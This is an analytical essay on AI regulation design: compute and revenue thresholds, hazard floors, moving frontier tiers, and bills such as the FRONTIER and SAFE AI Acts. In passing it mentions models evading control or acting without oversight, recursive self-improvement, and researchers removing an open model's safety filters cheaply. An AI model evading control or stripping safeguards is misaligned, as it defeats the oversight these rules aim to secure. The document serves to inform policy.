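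The tiers then depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the past 36 months. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending threshold for a tier. A lab that raised $3 billion from investors, spent all of it on training and earned $20 million would stay in the lowest tier, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

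Each tier keeps the duties of the one below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.

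Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. While an auditor checks whether the company keeps its own promises, the verifier checks whether those promises and the company's safeguards are good enough, and it can access unredacted records at any time. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

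Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore pass with more remaining risk than a less useful one. A hazard floor normally requires the same protection for a given dangerous ability, however useful the model is otherwise.

The bill does treat danger as absolute in its definition of catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. Information does not count if the public can already find it from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company could not excuse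 its model's answers by pointing out that a free chatbot gives the same ones. However, a separate clause covers help with weapons only where that help "is not publicly available", and a company could argue that a downloadable model makes it publicly available.

These hazard definitions apply only above 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their frameworks and test each frontier model against them. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar provision for companies in the top tier. In both cases, a dangerous capability does not by itself bring a model under the rule.

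The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years and set them at the level that best separates the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk from the rest. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that efficient models below the threshold had become just as dangerous as those above it, the official would have to ask Congress to cover them.

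A threshold that can only rise would suit the top tier of a hybrid design, because models that fell below it as it rose would still be covered by the hazard floor. Under the FRONTIER Act, those models would leave federal oversight altogether.

The bill's strongest power applies to every tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The well-funded lab with little revenue would therefore be subject to these orders, but it would have no auditor or verifier, so the government might not learn of a risk in time to issue one.

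The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, and was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of the main bills for the news site Transformer, the new version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards.

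### Licensing and limits on growth

Two other proposals from late 2026 would give the government more control over individual models. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the verification. The tier boundary matters a great deal in a licensing scheme because only models above it need permission.

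The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. She was referring to states' freedom to adopt stricter rules, not to a hazard floor for models.

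The draft's new idea is to limit the speed of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

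A growth limit suits novel frontier risk better than a list of dangerous abilities, because a regulator can require that a model not be too much stronger than the last one without knowing what the stronger model might do wrong. But capabilities also grow quickly at companies that are catching up. A start-up that distils a leading model may improve tenfold in a few months without surpassing the best existing model. CAISI would have to decide whether to measure growth from a company's own previous model or from the best existing one, and only the second baseline would make the limit follow the frontier.

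The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. By then, any compute threshold fixed at passage would cover a different set of models.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's waiting period

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. Its compute threshold was 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's top tier and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's 10^26, which made it the broadest federal text by that measure.

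The powers in Anthropic's draft bill were narrower. The draft would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later promised to rewrite that wording because it was not precise enough. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

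A law with a low threshold is not necessarily strict. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, requires testing, and has a regulator that can withdraw a model from the market. Anthropic's draft used the same threshold but relied on a court case that the government would have to win while the danger was imminent.

Anthropic's chief executive made a more demanding proposal the next month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and two measures to slow development. One would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

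The wait applies when a model is much stronger than earlier ones, so its trigger moves with the frontier and doesn't depend on a compute threshold or a list of dangerous abilities. It also covers use inside the company before release, which most tier systems overlook even though the dangerous step might happen then. Ninety days would give testers time to look for unexpected traits before these could carry over to the model's successor.

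Like CAISI's growth limits, the wait needs a measure of "much stronger". Pretraining loss is a possible but incomplete measure. A company near the cut-off could also split one large improvement into several small releases, each below the trigger, so the rule would need to add up gains over time, as the EU does when it treats all versions built from one large training run as a single model.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) define pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given country. A fixed level is easier to write into law than a relative one, but the government would have to set a new level each time developers reached the old one. They add that slowing the American frontier would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to distil from. If that is right, a top-tier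 rule also affects how soon less advanced developers acquire dangerous abilities.

### Proposals built on levels of danger

Some policy groups have based their tiers on danger from the start. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that sorted AI systems into low, medium, high and extremely high concern, based on how likely they were to have abilities that posed a major security risk. The bill used compute figures as a starting point, which a new federal agency could revise. Most systems would be of low concern and face almost no duties, but developers would need a permit for those of high concern.

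Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed five tiers in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system weak in all three faces no special rules, and one strong in a single property faces rules that depend on its use. If a system is strong in two, its developer must register the training run and, before release, produce a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of major harm is below an agreed level. For a system strong in all three, the government must approve a safety plan before training starts. The top tier adds a compute limit. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agree to lift the limit.

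Aguirre's four lower tiers are absolute, so a competitor's progress does not move a system from one to another. A small model strong in all three properties would face the same rules as a large one. But "strong" generality is much harder to test for than a specific ability such as helping to make a pathogen. The ban at the top is a fixed compute threshold, so better algorithms would let developers build increasingly capable systems without crossing it. Aguirre does cap the compute used to run a model as well as to train it, which makes it harder to get around the ban by having a smaller model reason for longer.

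*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document from November, borrows from older safety regulation, which sorts American nuclear facilities into hazard categories and laboratories that handle pathogens into biosafety levels, each with its own required protections. The framework would have federal agencies and the national laboratories write a similar scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government would define each level, whereas the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws let companies define their own.

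A biosafety level depends on the pathogen, not on the laboratory's size or whether others hold the same sample. If AI levels applied to every developer in the same way, they would form a hazard floor. But the framework's title limits it to frontier AI, and a scale that applies only to the most advanced models would have the same gap as the Code of Practice.

### The designs compared

The table gives the July text of the FRONTIER Act because it has the most detailed tiers. A "fixed" line stays where it is until a legislature or regulator changes it.

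| Design and status | Tiers and triggers | Main duties | Fixed, moving or tied to a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Above 10^26 operations; above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security and test results | Both lines fixed; underlying definition tied to capability |
| AI Diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Closed models above 10^26 operations, unless weaker than the best open-weight model | Licence to export weights | Fixed minimum; exemption moves with open-weight models |
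| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 operations; stricter if revenue exceeds $500 million | All: model reports, incident reports. Large: safety framework, summaries of internal risks | Fixed |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours and registration for large developers | Fixed |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar, with yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Fixed |
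| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Above 10^26 operations; large: $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending; very large: $5 billion and $10 billion | All: model and incident reports. Large: framework and audit. Very large: independent verification | Fixed, but a regulator may raise the lines |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Approval before release | Decision on each model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models | Government testing and standards; possible limits on growth | Growth limits would move with capabilities |
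| Anthropic's leaked draft | 10^25 FLOP | Court may block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Fixed |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposal) | A much stronger model than before | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next | Moving |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Four levels of concern | From almost none to a permit | Tied to capability, with compute as a starting point |
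| Aguirre's tiers (proposal) | Strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence; top tier above 10^27 FLOP | From none to a ban | Lower tiers tied to capability; top line fixed |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (proposal) | Hazard levels set by government | Safeguards that increase with the level | Tied to capability |

If the start-up's language model discussed earlier, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, no state law would cover it, and neither would the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. The 2023 order would not have covered it either, because the training data was ordinary text. The Center for AI Policy's bill might have, but only if the agency looked beyond the initial compute figures. The model's place in Aguirre's tiers would depend on whether it was generally strong, which is not quite the relevant question.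 A government hazard scale would describe the model best, if the scale applied outside the frontier and somebody had tested for the ability.

A record-breaking model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would also fall below the compute threshold in all three states and in the FRONTIER Act, though a company might well treat it as its flagship. Anthropic's draft would cover it, as EU law does. Amodei's proposed wait would apply whatever the compute, because the model is much stronger than its predecessors, and the SAFE AI Act's growth limits could also apply.

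The designs that handle the start-up's model well therefore differ from those that handle the record-breaking one. The SAFE AI Act could come closest to handling both, since the government would write its safety standards and could limit growth at the frontier. But Hashim and colleagues describe no separate tier for less advanced models with a dangerous ability in any of the three congressional bills. To make the SAFE AI Act a hybrid, Congress would have to extend the Act's standards to any model that reached a stated level of hazard, and require enough testing below the frontier to find such models.

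## The case for a permanent hazard floor with a moving top tier

Bills like the SAFE AI Act leave a gap below the frontier, which matters only if dangerous models appear there. Supporters of a hybrid expect them to appear soon because training gets cheaper every year. An ability that only the richest developers can produce today will be within reach of much smaller ones in a few years.

Few people have argued for the whole design. Most of the case comes from writers who defend only the hazard floor or only the moving top tier, or who describe how capabilities spread without proposing tiers.

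### Two questions about a model

A regulator needs to know whether a model can do something already known to be dangerous, and whether it might do something dangerous that nobody has tested for. A known hazard depends only on the model, while the chance of a surprise also depends on how much experience people have with similar models.

The Institute for Law & AI's article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, argues that the use of a compute threshold depends on which of these risks a policy targets. It also says governments could set several thresholds, each with duties that fit the degree or nature of the risk. Koessler and colleagues similarly write that compute, capability and risk thresholds cannot replace each other because each has its own function.

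OpenAI's GPT-3 illustrates both questions. Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, who helped write the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, published a shorter article in 2024 that is also called *Frontier AI Regulation*. They point out that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how well it responded when asked to "think step-by-step", and that a similarly capable open-source model appeared roughly two years after GPT-3. The step-by-step trick was harmless, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for as long and spread as quickly.

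Heim and Koessler consider models above the current frontier the most important ones to cover, because their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. They also give a reason for the top tier to move, which is that the case for covering models because they might be dangerous weakens as people learn what models of that size can do. By the time a model leaves the top tier, people will have used similar ones for a year or two and would probably have noticed a serious problem. A new model of a familiar size could still surprise them if its developer trained it in an unfamiliar way.

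The two questions also call for different attitudes to error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where a harmless model gets a burdensome audit, from false negatives, where a dangerous one gets too little scrutiny, and notes that people differ over which they would rather risk. Legislators can accept many false positives in a top tier because it affects a few rich companies, but they can't impose expensive duties on mere suspicion through a floor that reaches start-ups. With a single threshold, they have to choose one balance between the two errors for every company.

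### How a capability reaches smaller developers

The main theory of what happens after the frontier moves on comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025). They study how much performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute, which depends on chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. Their longer 2023 version expresses this as p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which the algorithms available at the time, f_a, turn into performance, p. Both functions improve over time.

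These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also raise the performance developers can get for a given budget, so those already ahead advance further (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a leading company, a mid-sized company and a group with very little money, each with a constant budget. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the leading company reaches it, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the small group. By then the leader is far beyond X and may have discovered a Capability Y.

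This is a problem for any threshold tied to the largest training run. Suppose the small group's budget is a thousandth of the leader's. If both budgets stay constant and both pay the same price for chips, the group's models will always use a thousandth of the leader's compute. A top tier that starts at a tenth of the largest run will never cover the group, even though the group eventually acquires every ability the leader once had.

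In practice, the time in which only leading companies have a new capability can be longer or shorter than in the model. Leading companies have lengthened it by increasing their spending faster than others and keeping many of their algorithmic advances secret. Publishing or stealing an AI model's weights ends it at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight ones. The gap can be smaller for a particular hazard. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its new open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

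Some dangers first appear in models below the frontier. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, yet they think tools like it could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A tier that covers only frontier models would miss such a tool from the day its developer released it.

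Pilz and colleagues want governments to scrutinize the largest developers, but they do not propose a hybrid. In the 2023 version, they expected this scrutiny to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". To deal with the spread of capabilities, they rely mainly on the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its arrival in the wrong hands. In that time, companies can warn governments, defenders can use the most advanced models to find weaknesses, and regulators can tighten controls on laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Pilz and colleagues warn that regulating who creates dangerous models gets harder as more people become able to create them.

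They make an exception for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. They say governments may have to limit the spread of such abilities. Their theory is good evidence that a top tier alone is not enough, but it supports a floor mainly for hazards that are hard to defend against, which suggests a short list of hazards.

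### A stylised example

A simple calculation shows how quickly a moving threshold can stop covering a hazard. It uses round numbers and assumes smooth growth, whereas real progress comes in jumps.

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP and produced the first model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The compute used in the largest run then grows 4.5-fold a year, while more efficient algorithms cut the compute needed for the same ability by a factor of six each year. The top tier starts at a tenth of the largest run's compute.

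After t years, the top tier starts at 10^25 × 4.5^t FLOP, and a new model needs 10^26 / 6^t FLOP to have the ability. The two amounts are equal when (4.5 × 6)^t = 10, so t is about 0.70 years, or 8 months. After that, a developer can train a new model with the ability and stay out of the top tier. If the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, only efficiency matters, so the equation becomes 6^t = 10 and new models with the ability can fall below the threshold after about 15 months.

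If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the moving threshold loses the hazard after about 11 months and the fixed one after about 25.

| Training compute (FLOP) | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Start of the moving top tier | 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
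| Needed for the hazard, if efficiency improves sixfold a year | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Needed for the hazard, if efficiency improves threefold a year | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The moving threshold fails first because it rises while the compute needed for the ability falls. After two years at the sixfold rate, a developer could train a model with the ability using anywhere from 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a seventyfold range, without entering the top tier. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cheapest such model would cost about $2 million in compute, even if chip prices had not fallen.

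Widening the top tier to start at a hundredth of the largest training run would keep new models in it for about 17 months instead of 8, but the tier would also include many more harmless models.

The assumed growth of the largest run may be too fast, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 stayed within 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run stopped growing, the moving threshold would stay at 10^25 and stop covering the hazard after 15 months, just as the fixed one does. Other simplifications make the example too optimistic. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes developers compressing the abilities of large systems into models that run on consumer devices. Someone who starts from a published model that already has the ability may need hardly any training.

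The fixed threshold's failure is the more important result for a hybrid, because it means a floor set at a fixed amount of compute does not work as a hazard floor. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. Halving it every year would be too slow at either rate of improvement. At the sixfold rate, it would have to drop from 10^26 to less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP within three years, low enough to cover the start-up's model in the earlier examples. In just under four years it would reach 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guide figure for general-purpose models. The floor would then cover nearly every language model on the market, most of which would still be harmless.

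Defining the floor by capability avoids this. A rule for "any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon" needs no amendment when developers can produce that ability with less compute. A compute threshold could still serve as the first filter, deciding which developers must test for the ability. Regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly, but a developer above it would face the floor's other duties only if its model had the ability.

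### What each tier should require

Heim and Koessler propose that the more crudely a measure tracks risk, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A model's place relative to the frontier is a crude sign of danger, while a demonstrated ability to help with a weapon is a much better one. The top tier should therefore mostly require developers to investigate their models and report what they find to the regulator, and the floor should require them to act on known hazards.

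Developers covered by the floor know exactly what they are trying to prevent, so they can use safeguards specific to the hazard. For example, Anderljung and Korinek suggest that only vetted researchers should have access to systems that can identify new pathogens. A model that finds unknown software flaws should help defenders fix them before hackers can use it.

Weight security belongs in the floor because anyone who steals a closed model's weights could presumably remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The theft is just as harmful if the model is two years behind the frontier, so the duty to secure its weights should not expire when a better model appears.

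Publishing model weights is the hardest case because open-weight models have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's article suggests a lower compute threshold for open models, at least for some duties. Under a hazard floor, the natural rule would be that nobody may publish the weights of a model with a listed ability without first removing that ability and showing that others cannot easily restore it. Small developers could also comply more cheaply by preventing the model from learning the ability at all, and Anderljung and Korinek mention leaving certain material out of the training data to do this. A start-up that succeeded would not need a security team capable of guarding a dangerous model.

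The duties within the floor should vary between models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two models with the same ability may need different release conditions if people can easily get a substitute for one of them or defences against it are already in place.

The top tier covers models whose dangers are not yet known, so its duties should be broad and should start before training, as the EU's duty to notify usually does.

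The top tier should also get a different kind of testing. For the floor, testers can check whether a model has any of a few listed abilities. For the top tier, Anderljung and Korinek want independent experts with a "searching attitude", who look for flaws instead of running fixed benchmarks. This takes much more skilled work, which would be wasted on a model that resembles dozens already in use.

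*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities do not address unknown ways of failing, and therefore prefers compute as the trigger for its strictest controls. Requiring developers to test their models has the same weakness. The top tier therefore also needs other safeguards, such as releasing a model in stages, monitoring how people use it and reporting incidents quickly, so that a developer can respond to dangers its testers missed.

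Top-tier developers should also protect their weights as a precaution, because a theft would end the critical period before anyone had used that time. Heim and Koessler would let companies drop such precautions if they turn out to be unnecessary. A hybrid makes that easier to accept, because a model with a listed ability would keep its protection under the floor, while the others could return to ordinary security without leaving a known hazard exposed.

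### Who writes the list

A hazard floor needs a list of hazards, and companies have already written some, though one objection is that any list will be vague and incomplete. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Another covers sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. The rules for dual-use research of concern, meaning biological research that could enable mass harm, are a precedent outside AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes those rules as the most technically mature attempt in the life sciences to govern dangerous capabilities by threshold.

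The vagueness is still a problem. The same paper describes the thresholds that governments, companies and campaigners have proposed for AI as largely qualitative. A company can decide for itself what "significantly help" means and revise that definition as it learns, but a law that applies to hundreds of developers needs a test with a passing score, and two honest testers should get the same result.

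Gaps in the hazard list are less serious in a hybrid than in a rule that consists only of a list, because the top tier can supply new entries. If Pilz and colleagues are right that the largest developers usually encounter a dangerous ability first, then their testers are in the best position to find and describe it. The regulator can add the ability to the list, and smaller developers can use the tests that the larger ones have already paid for. This would not work for specialized tools like AlphaFold, which may never pass through the top tier. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar point about systems trained on particular kinds of data, which may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks. Experts in biology or chemistry would have to propose the entries for such systems.

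The list would also have to grow quickly. In the stylised example, the regulator has eight months between when the hazard first appears and when the first new model could escape the top tier. Researchers took nine months to discover step-by-step prompting in GPT-3. If a hazard stayed hidden that long, developers below the top tier could reach it before the regulator knew to list it. At the threefold rate, the regulator would have about two months left to list the hazard after its discovery. An ordinary rulemaking would be too slow in either case, so a hybrid needs a way to list a hazard provisionally within weeks and settle the exact wording afterwards.

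### When a permanent floor should end

A permanent floor may stay in force after the danger it was meant to address has passed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. If defenders have used AI to find and fix most of the software flaws that a model can exploit, the model's hacking ability is much less dangerous than it was. A permanent floor would still require developers to pay for safeguards against it, and would affect more developers every year.

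Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a broader objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to make good use of "adaptation buffers" than to try to stop capabilities from spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* describes these buffers as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, which is close to Pilz and colleagues' critical period. The objection is strong against a floor that tries to keep a capability rare forever, but weaker against one that keeps safeguards on new models only while society builds good enough defences.

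Supporters can therefore add a removal test. The regulator would take a hazard off the list only after finding that a model with the hazardous ability, used without safeguards, could no longer cause large-scale harm. Some hazards might never pass this test, and none would drop off just because the frontier had moved or a set number of years had passed, which is the sense in which the floor would be "permanent". For hacking, the evidence might be that defenders have fixed the relevant flaws in critical systems. For biological weapons, it might be that every supplier of made-to-order DNA screens its orders and that hospitals have effective treatments. The Institute for Law & AI's article similarly says that regulators could raise or eliminate compute thresholds once adequate protective measures exist.

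Many AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some existing baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This works well if existing systems are safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines in AI may create a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. If a removal test were based only on whether one more dangerous model would add much to those already available, the first few dangerous models could be enough to abolish the floor. The test should instead be based on how much harm the ability can still do.

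Somebody may already have published a model with the hazardous ability and no safeguards. The hazard would stay on the list because the danger is just as great, but safeguards on new models might prevent little harm while anyone can download the old one. The regulator could keep the testing and incident reports, suspend the duties that no longer achieve anything, and restore them if a new model made the ability much easier to use. A floor is most useful before anyone publishes such a model, and a country that adopts one late may get little protection from the hazards that published models already pose.

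## The case for a single threshold or for covering companies instead

A hybrid gives a regulator a lot to do, including maintaining the list of hazards, getting small developers to test for them, following the frontier and adjusting the top tier. Several writers think a simpler rule would work as well or better, but they disagree about which one. Some want a single threshold that rises with the frontier, while others want a fixed low cap. A third group would regulate large companies instead of models, and a fourth would have an expert agency keep one legal definition up to date.

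### One threshold that rises with the frontier

Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) make the most detailed case for a single moving threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They recommend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the lower figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

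Because algorithms keep improving, compute is a poor guide to any fixed level of ability, but comparing models from the same period largely avoids this problem. A regulator can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly, and the authors would focus on those most likely to show something new. They accept an imperfect threshold because the European Commission can still designate a model below it.

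Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar argument about American rules in 2024. It said that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, while a slowly rising compute threshold would limit testing to a handful of the largest companies. If tests of one generation of models found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold for the next. In Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests covering any system whose compute is within one order of magnitude of the highest-compute model at the time.

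Erben and colleagues identify three pressures on the threshold. Better algorithms push it down, while societal adaptation and the regulator's limited staff push it up. Staffing matters because any reduction in the threshold would greatly increase the number of models to assess.

They propose combining two ways of updating the threshold. The first is a formula that ties it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The formula could instead follow the general trend in frontier training compute, so that a single unusual run matters less. The second is a scheduled review, which they suggest holding twice a year, of how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. Frontier compute doubles roughly every six months, so each review would have to set the threshold for where the frontier is going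 to be.

Companies could game either a formula or fixed review dates. A formula relies on what the leading developers disclose. If one of them revealed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a formula that set the threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would put it at 10^26 and exempt every new model below that, including the company's own smaller ones. With fixed review dates, developers could time their training runs to suit the calendar. For these reasons the paper leans towards a standing expert body that reassesses the threshold continuously, although companies would find this harder to plan around. Regulators could make planning easier by publishing non-binding forecasts, since the threshold could change during a large training run, which typically takes two to six months.

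The paper leaves policymakers to choose between two aims, and their choice largely decides whether one threshold is enough. They could examine the models that cross it first to learn "what is coming down the pipeline", or they could cover every model with a given level of capability. For early warning, regulators need to examine only the first few models of each generation, and they can raise the threshold once testers understand those models. If they want full coverage, they have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

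Erben and colleagues design their rule to give early warning. They expect capabilities to spread to cheaper models, but they want regulators to respond mainly with "alternative regulatory mechanisms" and to lower the threshold only as a last resort. Lowering it would bring in many old models, and the law might then need to exclude models developed before a certain date.

A supporter of a hybrid could accept nearly all of this as a plan for the top tier. The disagreement is about the alternative mechanisms. A hazard floor would be one such mechanism, but the EU doesn't have one. If the Commission raised the threshold first and worked out the alternatives later, more models would fall into the gap below the top tier.

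The proposal in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* has a related weakness. It explains what to do when tests find nothing, but leaves open whether thresholds should eventually rise or fall once dangerous capabilities reach smaller models. That question has become more pressing. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* reports that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If a generation of models fails its tests, the argument for raising the threshold no longer applies.

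Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP also looks less safe than it did in 2025. Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they called the measurements highly uncertain. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier. A hybrid has the same problem if its top tier measures the frontier by compute alone.

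### A low cap that does not follow the frontier

A threshold that follows the frontier never stops anyone from training larger models. People who think one of the next few generations of models could be catastrophic see this as its main defect. They would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, set well below what today's largest runs use.

The 10^24 FLOP figure goes back at least to *Taking control* (2023), which recommended a worldwide moratorium above that amount, with a possible exception for one secure multinational laboratory. The paper called the figure a starting point for the laboratory to update, and noted that the vast majority of AI development uses far less compute.

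Other proposals set very different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists values from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Above the lower ones, only a joint international laboratory could continue. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above some amount of compute. Their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

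The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

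MIRI acknowledges that little evidence supports any particular compute threshold. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its compute, but loss is only a rough guide to real-world abilities, and the laws hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

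They therefore set the cap below models that they do not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), which are just above it. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. They left this margin partly because they imagine the agreement taking effect in one or two years, when 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now.

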